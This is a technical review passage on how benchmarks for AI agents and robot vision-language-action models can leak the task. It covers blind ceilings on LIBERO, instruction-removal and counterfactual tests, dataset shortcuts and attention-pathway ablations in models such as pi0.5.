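*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of AI agents. One of its principles is task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, violated this principle. Some requests were deliberately impossible, and leaving the database unchanged counted as success. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

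A do-nothing agent is easy to run, and some newer benchmarks report one. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reports 0 successes in 397 tasks. That is reassuring, but it rules out only the crudest flaw. Doing nothing would not clean a bowl in ALFWorld either, and Patrol still solves every unseen game. An audit for leaks has to go further:

1. List everything the agent receives at each step, using the actual prompts and code. Include error messages, object numbers, action lists and the history.
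2. Make two copies of a room that differ only in where the target is. Run the same commands in both and compare what the agent receives. The observation should differ when the agent reaches the target. Anything else that differs is a possible leak.
3. Look for inputs that duplicate each other. According to *GTR-Turbo* (2025), the visual version of ALFWorld supplies a text description along with each image, so its researchers removed the text before training agents to act from images.
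4. Write a script that follows the task structure and reads only the suspected leak. Compare it with a script that reads only the intended input, and report both for each task type.
5. Replace the suspected leak with something misleading in the same format, then test the scripts and the trained agents. Disturb the intended input as well, separately and together with the leak.
6. If the agents fail, train one on disturbed episodes before concluding that they cannot perceive.

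*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of giving language-model agents memory and reasoning. On ALFRED, the agents received first-person images and a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. The researchers openly supplied this list to help with perception.

One of the seven tasks they used is to put a heated apple in the fridge. If the apple were in different places in two copies of the kitchen, the lists would differ as soon as the agent came close enough to see it in one of them. The agent could learn that the apple is there without recognising it in the image, much as an ALFWorld agent can learn about the bowl from a new "take" entry.

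Even with the list, the agent has to move around until the object is in view and close by. In one failed episode, it kept checking nearby drawers and never found what it needed. A script that moved around the room until "apple" appeared on the list would measure how hard that search is, though it might reach the 200-step limit first.

An informative test of the agents would black out the images and keep the list, then restore the images and put false objects on the list. It would need more than seven tasks, because with only seven, a single success or failure changes the score by 14 points. The list may not distort comparisons between types of memory, since every version of the agent receives it. But a high success rate with the list present is not evidence that the model can recognise an apple in an image.

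## Checking whether the scene already gives away the task

In robot-arm benchmarks, the camera image can give away the task, much as ALFWorld's action list reveals the state of the room. If a certain set of groceries is on the table only when the task is to pick up the soup, an agent that recognises the set doesn't need to read the instruction. Testers can measure this leak before running any model by counting how many tasks go with each scene.

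### Calculating the blind ceiling

Imagine an agent that controls its arm perfectly, knows every scene in the benchmark, and never receives an instruction. The best it can do is recognise the scene and carry out the task that is most common there. The blind ceiling for an agent without language is therefore the average, over scenes, of the probability of the most likely task:

C = Σ P(s) × max P(t | s)

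Here s is a scene, P(s) is the share of test episodes set in it, and P(t | s) is the probability that the request in that scene is task t.

The standard LIBERO evaluation, as *LeanWAM* (2026) describes it, runs each of a suite's ten tasks 50 times, for 500 episodes. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, where the bowl might have to go in the drawer or on the stove. Each task is equally likely, so an agent that sees the scene but not the instruction has an expected success rate of at most 10%. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each scene in the other three suites corresponds to a single task, which makes this ceiling as high as 100%. If two of the ten tasks shared a scene, the agent would have to guess between them, and the ceiling would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.

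An agent that never reads its instructions can average at most 77.5% over the four suites. OpenVLA, an early open VLA, averages 76.5% in Lian and colleagues' comparison. That average alone doesn't rule out that OpenVLA ignores its instructions, but its 79.2% on LIBERO-Goal does.

The 10% figure assumes that the agent carries out one task per episode. LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the room is in the requested state, so an agent with no instruction could turn on the stove, then move the bowl, and get two chances to succeed. The figure also assumes that the objects' exact starting positions don't reveal the task.

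### Success rates without the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction at test time from three published VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT (a successor to OpenVLA), π0 and π0.5 (both from Physical Intelligence). Lian and colleagues instead trained a VLA called Qwen3-VL-GR00T without instructions and compared it with the normal version.

| Model, with / without the instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
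|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ceiling | up to 100% | up to 100% | 10% | up to 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% / 83.2% | 98.4% / 98.2% | 97.9% / 10.0% | 94.5% / 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% / 68.2% | 98.2% / 56.6% | 98.0% / 10.2% | 92.4% / 71.6% |
| π0 | 96.8% / 28.0% | 98.8% / 26.8% | 95.8% / 3.4% | 85.2% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T (retrained) | 97.8% / 90.2% | 98.8% / 99.6% | 97.4% / 9.8% | 92.0% / 86.0% |

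The ceiling is a property of the data, and the best blind agents score close to it. OpenVLA-OFT and the retrained model complete nearly every LIBERO-Object task without an instruction, so the scene must identify the task there. On LIBERO-Goal, both score less than one percentage point from 10%. On LIBERO-Long, neither scores above 86.0%, which doesn't settle whether a couple of its tasks share a scene.

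A normal score on LIBERO-Object is therefore no evidence that a model uses its instructions, but a score of 95% or more on LIBERO-Goal is strong evidence that it uses them at least well enough to distinguish ten familiar sentences.

Some models fall much further below the ceiling than others. On the same LIBERO-Object scenes without the instruction, the three published VLAs scored 98.2% (OpenVLA-OFT), 56.6% (π0.5) and 26.8% (π0). π0 averaged only 18.5% over the four suites, which hardly fits Fang and colleagues' statement that all the models retain high performance without language. On LIBERO-Goal it scored 3.4%, less than it would have scored by always completing the same task, so it must often have completed no task at all.

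π0.5 is an intermediate case. Fang and colleagues plotted where it grasped in 50 trials with no instruction, and most of the grasps were still around the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene.

### Whether the blank itself causes the failure

π0 and π0.5 may have lost success because they relied on the instruction or because a blank one disrupted them. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, provide evidence of disruption. They tested both models with a blank instruction and with the single command "do something" in place of every instruction. They also tested modified versions that use steering, a method in which the model predicts an action with and without the instruction and then exaggerates the difference.

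| Version, blank / "do something" | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29.8% / 29.2% | 41.2% / 43.4% | 4.6% / 2.2% | 25.2% / 30.2% |
| π0 with steering | 77.4% / 79.0% | 95.4% / 96.2% | 6.8% / 5.4% | 74.0% / 69.4% |
| π0.5 | 65.0% / 47.8% | 51.8% / 56.2% | 11.4% / 10.8% | 72.0% / 72.8% |
| π0.5 with steering | 87.0% / 86.6% | 99.4% / 99.2% | 10.8% / 9.2% | 84.8% / 81.4% |

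When the instruction is blank, the two predictions should be identical, so steering has no difference to amplify. Indeed, changing the steering strength from 1.25 to 3 barely affected the modified π0's average on blank instructions, which stayed between 63% and 66%. The large gains over plain π0 must therefore come from differences in training, probably because the modified version was trained with some instructions missing. If so, much of plain π0's failure came from its unfamiliarity with blank instructions.

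Another of their tests supports this. They gave each word an 80% chance of being replaced by a mask symbol, which left a word or two of most instructions. Plain π0 averaged 7.8% on these, compared with 25.2% on blank instructions. A few real words give more information than none, so the lower score suggests the damaged sentences confused the model.

One version of π0.5, trained on many paraphrases of each instruction, scored 13.8% on LIBERO-Goal with blank instructions and 15.0% with "do something". The 15.0% is 75 successes in 500 episodes, compared with 50 at a ceiling of 10%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may sometimes have completed a second task after its first, or the starting positions may reveal a little about the task. So 10% is a good approximation to the ceiling, but a cleverly designed agent could beat it without being told the task.

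### LIBERO-Plus and its blank instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes LIBERO's test episodes in seven ways: the arrangement of objects, the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 altered episodes, roughly 2,500 from each suite according to *NS-VLA* (2026).

Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25.3 points across ten models, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might understand language well, match a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. To test these, they replaced the instructions with blank ones. Success on LIBERO-Object stayed about the same, and they concluded that models "tend to ignore language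 instructions completely".

That conclusion is too broad. It fits OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, but on LIBERO-Goal the same kind of model drops from 97.9% to 10.0% without the instruction. Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' results, in which OpenVLA-OFT keeps 85.0% on LIBERO-Long and loses almost all of its performance on LIBERO-Goal. A later paper, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* by Xie and Alanwar (2026), cites the LIBERO-Plus test as showing a loss on LIBERO-Goal, which is also what we would expect from the ceiling.

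Averaging over suites where the instruction is redundant makes a model look robust to changes in wording when it may be fairly fragile. In Fang and colleagues' test, deleting the instruction altogether lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average by only 28 points, from 97.1% to 69.1%, because three of the four suites hardly need it. If the reworded episodes are spread evenly over the suites, the 15.6-point drop from rewording is more than half of the largest drop that bad wording could be expected to cause.

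The fragility is clearer in Zhan and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Goal alone. With simple word substitutions, π0 scored 91.4% and π0.5 scored 95.0%. When they described the wine bottle as a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", π0 fell to 7.4% and π0.5 to 30.4%. Both models use the instruction on this suite, but π0 in particular seems to use it as little more than a label for one of ten known tasks.

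Fei and colleagues also blacked out all the camera images, and the success rate fell to nearly zero, as expected for a robot arm that needs vision to reach for anything.

### Degrading the instruction in steps

Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT to test how its behaviour changes as the instruction becomes less readable. They started the robot in the scene of one task and gave it the instruction for another task that was also possible there, a design they took from Fang and colleagues' benchmark LIBERO-CF. They presented this instruction in six forms, from the original sentence to an empty one, and checked after each episode which task the robot had completed. They repeated the study with π0.5 in another 5,400 episodes.

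| Instruction on LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA-OFT completes the instructed task | π0.5 completes the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Random letters, or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

When the text is unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT defaults to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeds only when that happens to be the request. This explains the remaining 10–13% success rate, which is therefore not a sign that the model gets something from the text. The blind ceiling is based on the same strategy, though no one designed the model to use it.

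On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did the opposite. It completed the scene's usual task in 97–100% of episodes and the instructed one in 0–1%, even when the instruction was a normal sentence naming another object in view. Whether the model follows instructions depends on the kind of scene, even when the network is the same. A single version trained on all four suites followed the swapped instruction in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object.

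π0.5 was less consistent on LIBERO-Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Both the scene and the sentence influenced it, and when they conflicted it often failed at everything. With an unreadable instruction that did not conflict with the scene, it still completed 62–72% of the tasks.

LIBERO-Spatial has no swapped instructions because all its tasks have the same goal. With unreadable instructions, the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on this suite completed 61–64% of episodes, succeeding almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. The version trained on all four suites completed 82–86%.

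### Why a predictable instruction is easy to ignore

Lian and colleagues explain such behaviour with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The amount that the action and the instruction reveal about each other, once the image is known, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. On LIBERO-Goal, with ten equally likely tasks, this is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. On LIBERO-Object it is zero, so I(ℓ; a | v) must also be zero, and the demonstrations contain no connection between instruction and action that the image doesn't already account for. A model can then imitate them perfectly while ignoring the sentence.

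The entropy and the blind ceiling are related, but scenes with the same ceiling can have different entropies. If a scene has two equally likely tasks, the ceiling is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. If it has one task with a probability of 50% and five with 10% each, the ceiling is still 50% but the entropy is about 2.2 bits. The ceiling is more useful for interpreting a success rate, because it depends only on how often the best guess is right.

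Lian and colleagues infer that training on such data makes models use only vision. Their inequality shows that a model could do so without fitting the training data any worse, not that it will. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 could have relied on vision alone, as OpenVLA-OFT could, but it still gave the instruction some weight.

Xie and Alanwar tested the account directly by changing LIBERO-Goal so that the scene gave away the task. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task, and fine-tuned the original OpenVLA on these images. They trained a second copy on the same demonstrations without the squares. Because the colour identified the task, the blind ceiling (the highest success rate possible without the instruction) rose from 10% to 100%.

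The model did not learn to use the colour. When the square and the instruction conflicted, it followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of episodes. Xie and Alanwar think that the model could already use instructions when fine-tuning began, so learning the colours would hardly have improved its predictions. The result might have been different with longer training or a more prominent cue. Still, the trained model fails without its instruction on a benchmark that an agent could solve completely without reading it.

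### Evidence from other robot benchmarks

Lian and colleagues found a similar leak in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Over 24 tasks, a model trained without instructions scored 44.7%, close to the normal model's 47.8%. But the instruction seems to matter for some of these tasks and not for others. On six tasks that involve putting something away and closing the door or drawer, the model without instructions scored 54.0%, slightly better than the normal model's 50.3%. On four tasks that move an object off a plate, it scored 42.0%, much worse than the normal model's 58.5%.

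Lian and colleagues' results on SimplerEnv suggest the opposite. They trained on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested in this simulator, whose scenes look different from the recordings. The model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the normal model succeeded 55.2% of the time. They present the failure as proof that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. The comparison also shows that the normal model, trained on the same recordings, had not learned to rely on vision alone, or it would have failed as well.

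To estimate H(ℓ | v) on LIBERO-Goal, they measured their models' error in predicting the instruction from the image. The normal model's error was 8.5 nats per token (a token is a word or part of one), and the error of the model trained with their method was 9.5. They take the higher error as a sign that their method preserved the real uncertainty about the task. But a model that knew the ten instructions and couldn't tell which applied would have an error of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over the whole instruction. Both models did far worse, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether either one inferred the task from the scene.

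Their training method, LangForce, has the model predict actions both with and without the instruction. It then rewards actions from which the instruction is easier to guess than from the image alone, by maximising

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal. On a real robot with four vegetables in the same scene, it raised successes from 71 to 97 in 120 trials. Some of the gain may come from better grasping, since the success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that picked the wrong vegetable from one that dropped the right one.

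### How separately collected data creates the same shortcut

A scene can also give away the task because of how researchers assemble training data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory contributed a sub-dataset with its own room, cameras and tasks. If only one laboratory recorded people putting spoons on towels, the look of its room becomes a clue to that task.

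Xing and colleagues convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, so that similar images are close together, and measure the diversity of a sub-dataset as

diversity = 1 / E[exp(−k × d²)]

where d is the distance between two randomly chosen images, E is the average over pairs, and k sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images look alike, the average is near 1 and diversity is low. The same formula applied to pairs from different sub-datasets gives their disparity, meaning how little they resemble each other. They found that OXE's sub-datasets are much less diverse than ordinary image collections and barely overlap. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset.

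They then calculate how strongly this structure links a relevant factor, such as the task, to an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the strength of the link is

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets. The result is 1 when either factor determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated. With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, D is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each, D is 8 and the link is a third. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, but that narrows the task down only to four, so the blind ceiling falls from 100% to 25%.

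Overlap between sub-datasets also weakens the link. Xing and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit that reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, but this can't be right in general because the proportions matter too. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints, but one uses the first task and the first viewpoint 90% of the time and the other uses them 10% of the time. An agent that sees only the viewpoint could still guess the task correctly in 82% of cases.

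In a controlled test, researchers built pairs of sub-datasets from LIBERO-Spatial, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own bowl positions. They then tested models on the combinations missing from training, such as bowl positions from one sub-dataset filmed from the other's viewpoints. Models trained on narrow, widely separated ranges of viewpoints failed every time and tended to do the task paired with that viewpoint in training. More variety within each sub-dataset, or less distance between the two, reduced this tendency.

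Training on ten viewpoints instead of two made a small VLA called MiniVLA perform worse when each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint. It had no success on new combinations of task and viewpoint. LIBERO-Object has the same structure, with a different set of surrounding objects for every task.

In a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded in 20% of trials, and people scored it 0.6 out of 1 for following the viewpoint instead of the instruction. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success on the original two tasks rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero, even though the new recordings did not show either task from its missing viewpoint.

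The same mechanism may also explain failures of models trained on all of OXE, but this is less certain. Xing and colleagues asked three such models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, and all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset. This behavior fits their account, but they acknowledge that they did not identify which scene features triggered it.

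## Changing the request or moving the object instead of removing an input

In a standard robot-arm benchmark, several cues point to the same movement. For example, when the task in a LIBERO-Object scene is to pick up the butter, the groceries on the table identify the task, the instruction names the butter, and the butter is where it was in the demonstrations. An arm that goes to the butter could be using any of these cues. Removing one doesn't reveal which, because the others still lead the arm to the butter.

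A counterfactual test makes the cues disagree to show which one the agent follows. Chen and Chen did this for text by editing ALFWorld's observations and action lists separately. With a robot arm, the two basic changes are requesting a different object in the same scene, which *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) calls a counterfactual pair, and moving the object while keeping the same request. The arm's destination then shows which cue it followed. Three agents that would all pass the standard test respond to these changes as follows.

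| Agent | Same scene, new request | Same request, object moved |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-follower | Goes to the scene's usual target | Goes to the usual place |
| Place-memoriser | Goes to where the requested object stood in its own training scenes | Goes to the usual place |
| Grounded agent | Goes to the requested object | Goes to the object's new position |

Moving the object exposes both the scene-follower and the place-memoriser but doesn't distinguish between them. A new request exposes the scene-follower, but the place-memoriser will look grounded if the requested object is where it was during training. To tell these two and a grounded agent apart, a tester needs scenes where each would go to a different place.

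The change also has to alter the correct action. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) distinguish counterfactual changes, which require a different movement, from nuisance changes, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, after which the old movement still works. A model that has memorised one movement per task can still succeed after any number of nuisance changes. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 on both kinds of change. In every suite, both models scored lower on each counterfactual change than on any nuisance change, and at least 42 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

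### Moving, replacing and removing the target

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that modifies LIBERO's tasks by varying the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Models that score above 90% on standard LIBERO generally fell to around zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. However, π0.5 still completed 38% of episodes with moved objects on LIBERO-Goal, while OpenVLA and π0 completed none.

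Zhou and colleagues also tried cruder changes on a task where the arm puts salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm moved almost exactly as usual.

The nonsense instruction adds little evidence of shortcut learning, because this is a LIBERO-Object task and can be identified from the scene alone. The grasp at empty air is better evidence, since nothing in the image indicates an object there. It is still limited evidence, because no demonstration shows what to do when the target is missing, and the model has to output some movement.

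π0.5 uses its camera to steer, but it can steer towards the wrong object. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it, which a recorded movement could not do. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to whichever object now stood in the target's usual place. In nine trials they swapped the objects and then shifted the wrong object away from that place, and all nine times the arm followed it to its new position. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the models recall memorised sequences of actions therefore goes too far, at least for π0.5.

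Chen and colleagues also labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with changed requests or scenes. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, followed the changed requirement at least roughly in 27%, and behaved incoherently in only 4%. On LIBERO-Goal, it often performed some other demonstrated task instead of the requested one or the one the tester had started from. A model that ignored its instruction would not be expected to switch tasks when the wording changed.

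The original LIBERO-PRO figures for changed requests should be read with some caution, because Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions to the models before running their own tests. The broad pattern held after the correction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor that also disturbs episodes while they are running, again reports large weaknesses in models that score high on the standard tests.

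### A new request in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scenes and assigns new tasks that are possible in them. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that mostly target background objects, CF-Object has 10 that request a different grocery item, CF-Long has 10 long tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects the models never saw in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues scored every episode twice, once against the new request and once against the scene's usual task. They also recorded which objects the gripper touched, so a robot could get credit for choosing the right object even if it then dropped it.

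| Model | Completes the new request | Completes the scene's usual task | Touches the new target | Touches the usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

π0.5 completed a task in most episodes, but usually the wrong one, so poor motor control can't explain these results. It completed 24.4% of the new requests on CF-Spatial, its best result, and 5.8% on CF-Object, its worst.

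Fang and colleagues tested whether the usual target was drawing the arm away by removing it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeating the same requests. Average success across the three models doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So the models could carry out many of the new tasks but did something else when the usual target was present. Part of the gain may come from having one fewer object on the table, since even an arm that grasped at random would then pick the right one more often. The models still failed 60% of the time without the usual target, so its presence was not their only problem.

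Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same preference in newer models. They changed the instructions in LIBERO-Object scenes to name a different object, and tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The models went to the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and to the requested object in at most 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went to the original target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

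Jiang and colleagues could still identify the requested object from the models' internal states with a simple classifier. The name had reached the network, but it rarely determined where the arm went. A classifier can also pick up information that the network never uses, so this result does not show whether the name influenced the movement at all.

### Words tied to movements

An instruction can determine how the arm moves even when the model doesn't check what the words refer to. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with a coffee-making task in which the robot chooses between two objects, one above the other. Some instructions identify the object by position ("top" or "bottom") and others by colour ("red" or "blue"). The researchers then paired instructions and layouts in combinations that did not appear in training. They scored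 the robot on which object it tried to grasp, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on position words and 5% on colour words. A model that ignored the colour words would score about 50%, so the 5% score means that GR00T was responding to them but moving the arm the wrong way. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement. In the test, the red object was on top, and GR00T still moved the arm down.

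The 100% score on position words doesn't prove grounding either. "Bottom" calls for a downward movement in both layouts, so a model that always moved down when given that word would be right every time. Being-H0.5 instead tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5's scores are harder to interpret because they are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each, and at that sample size most of them are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

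Changing the order of a household task produced a similar failure. The same three models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When the researchers asked for fries and then a drink, the robots tended to reach for the burger, which came first in every demonstration. π0.5 completed 5% of these episodes, compared with an average of 52.5% on the two sequences it was trained on. GR00T completed 15% and Being-H0.5 completed none.

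Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, put the image and the instruction in conflict. They trained a small VLA on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. Then they changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's pose fixed, and checked whether the predicted movement went in the instructed direction. Choosing at random between the two directions would score 50%.

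| Image | Movement follows the instruction |
|---|---|
| The one recorded with this instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another from the same scene | 66% |
| One recorded during the opposite movement | 35% |

Without an image, the model followed the instruction in 63% of 100 cases, so the instruction had some influence on its own. With the conflicting image, the share fell well below 50%. Losing information would not by itself lower the share that far, so the image was influencing the movement in the opposite direction. This was a single model with a billion-parameter backbone, trained on movements that can usually be predicted from the image, so the percentages don't carry over to larger models.

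### Where six models go

When an arm goes to the wrong object in LIBERO-Object, it could be following the scene or going to a remembered position. Every target in this suite stands in one of only two positions during training. If the tester asks for the orange juice in a butter scene, and both targets had the same training position, either behaviour would take the arm to the butter. The results of Jiang and colleagues, and of Fang and colleagues on CF-Object, probably include both behaviours.

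In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose five pairs of scene and request in which the scene's usual target, the requested object and the place where that object had been in training were all in different positions. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because task success alone would not show where the arm went when it failed. In a second test, they kept the original request and swapped the positions of the target and another object. They ran both tests on six published VLAs, with 200 episodes per test, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA.

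| Model | Object moved: closes at old place | Object moved: closes on the object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 of 200 | 0 | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 197 of 200 | 0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
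| π0-FAST | 199 of 200 | 0 | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 of 200 | 42 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

When the object moved, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both went to its old place, but changing the request showed that they relied on different shortcuts. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA take what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, going where the scene's usual task would send them. The three π models usually take an instruction shortcut, changing destination when the request changes but going to where the requested object used to be.

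This fits the results of removing the instruction, where OpenVLA-OFT kept nearly all its success on LIBERO-Object and π0 lost most of it. It may also explain why π0.5, in Xie and Alanwar's study, often completed neither the requested task nor the usual one when the two conflicted. An arm that went to a remembered place and grasped a third object there would fail both tasks.

In this test, π0.5 was the only one of the six models that ever reached the moved object. Other models sometimes did so in a separate test on LIBERO-Goal, where Zhang and colleagues moved targets by different distances. π0.5 reached all targets moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. π0-FAST reached 80%, 50% and 3%, while π0 reached 42.5% of the targets moved by less than 20 cm and none of the others. A benchmark that moves objects by only a few centimetres would hardly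 detect π0.5's shortcut.

### The attention finds the object and the arm doesn't

π0.5 might return to the old place because it no longer knows where the object is. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the words for an object, such as "wine bottle", gave to each patch of the camera image. They started with PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which Physical Intelligence built the π models. When the bottle moved, PaliGemma's attention moved with it. π0.5's did too, with the share on the bottle's new position rising from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST it did not follow.

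Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the correct image patches was 6.4 times the image average. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5 for OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. π0.5 already had this advantage before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so its earlier robot training must have preserved something that π0 and π0-FAST lost in theirs.

Because attention is only indirect evidence, Zhang and colleagues also blocked parts of the network while it controlled the arm. The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. In the first, which they call the grounding pathway, the parts of the network that represent the image attend to the instruction, and the parts that produce the movement then attend to the image. The word "butter" can thus mark the image patches where the butter is. In the second, the direct pathway, the parts that produce the movement attend to the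 instruction directly. The researchers blocked a route by setting its attention weights to zero, which left the image, the instruction and the other route unchanged.

If π0.5 located the object but never used the information, they expected that blocking the grounding pathway would change nothing. If it used the information but something else overrode it, they expected that blocking that pathway would reduce the number of reaches, and that blocking the other route might increase it. They tested this on 200 episodes with moved objects.

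| Blocked | Reaches the moved object | Closes at the old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues did not count reaches in two of the five tasks, since the moved object landed in the suite's other training position, where the arm might have gone because of its training. This is why the table starts from 29 rather than about 42, and why the arm could complete 81 tasks with only 64 counted reaches.

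Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated reaches toward the moved object, so π0.5 had been using that pathway. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled those reaches and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81, even though it gave the model less access to its instruction. The instruction had been helping the arm find the object through the grounding pathway while sending it to the object's old location through the direct pathway.

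Another experiment supports this reading. With the grounding pathway blocked, Zhang and colleagues fed a different object's instruction into the direct pathway during the orange juice task. The gripper closed where that object had been during training in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the direct pathway carried nothing.

The separation is imperfect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The parts of the network that hold the instruction also carry information from the image, so the direct pathway isn't purely verbal. With both routes blocked in π0.5, the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 episodes, which suggests that the scene also steers the arm there. In π0, neither block produced any counted reaches, as one would expect of a model whose attention never followed the object. All of these results come from simulated LIBERO scenes with one robot arm.

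### Why removal had missed this

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already found much the same in *VLA-Trace*. When they stopped π0.5's actions from reading the instruction directly, success on LIBERO-Goal, LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object changed by at most 1.5 points, although on LIBERO-Long it fell from 93.5% to 39.0%. The direct pathway is a major reason for failure once the object has moved. Blocking it in the original scenes did not reveal this, because the direct and indirect pathways lead to the same place when the object is in its usual position.

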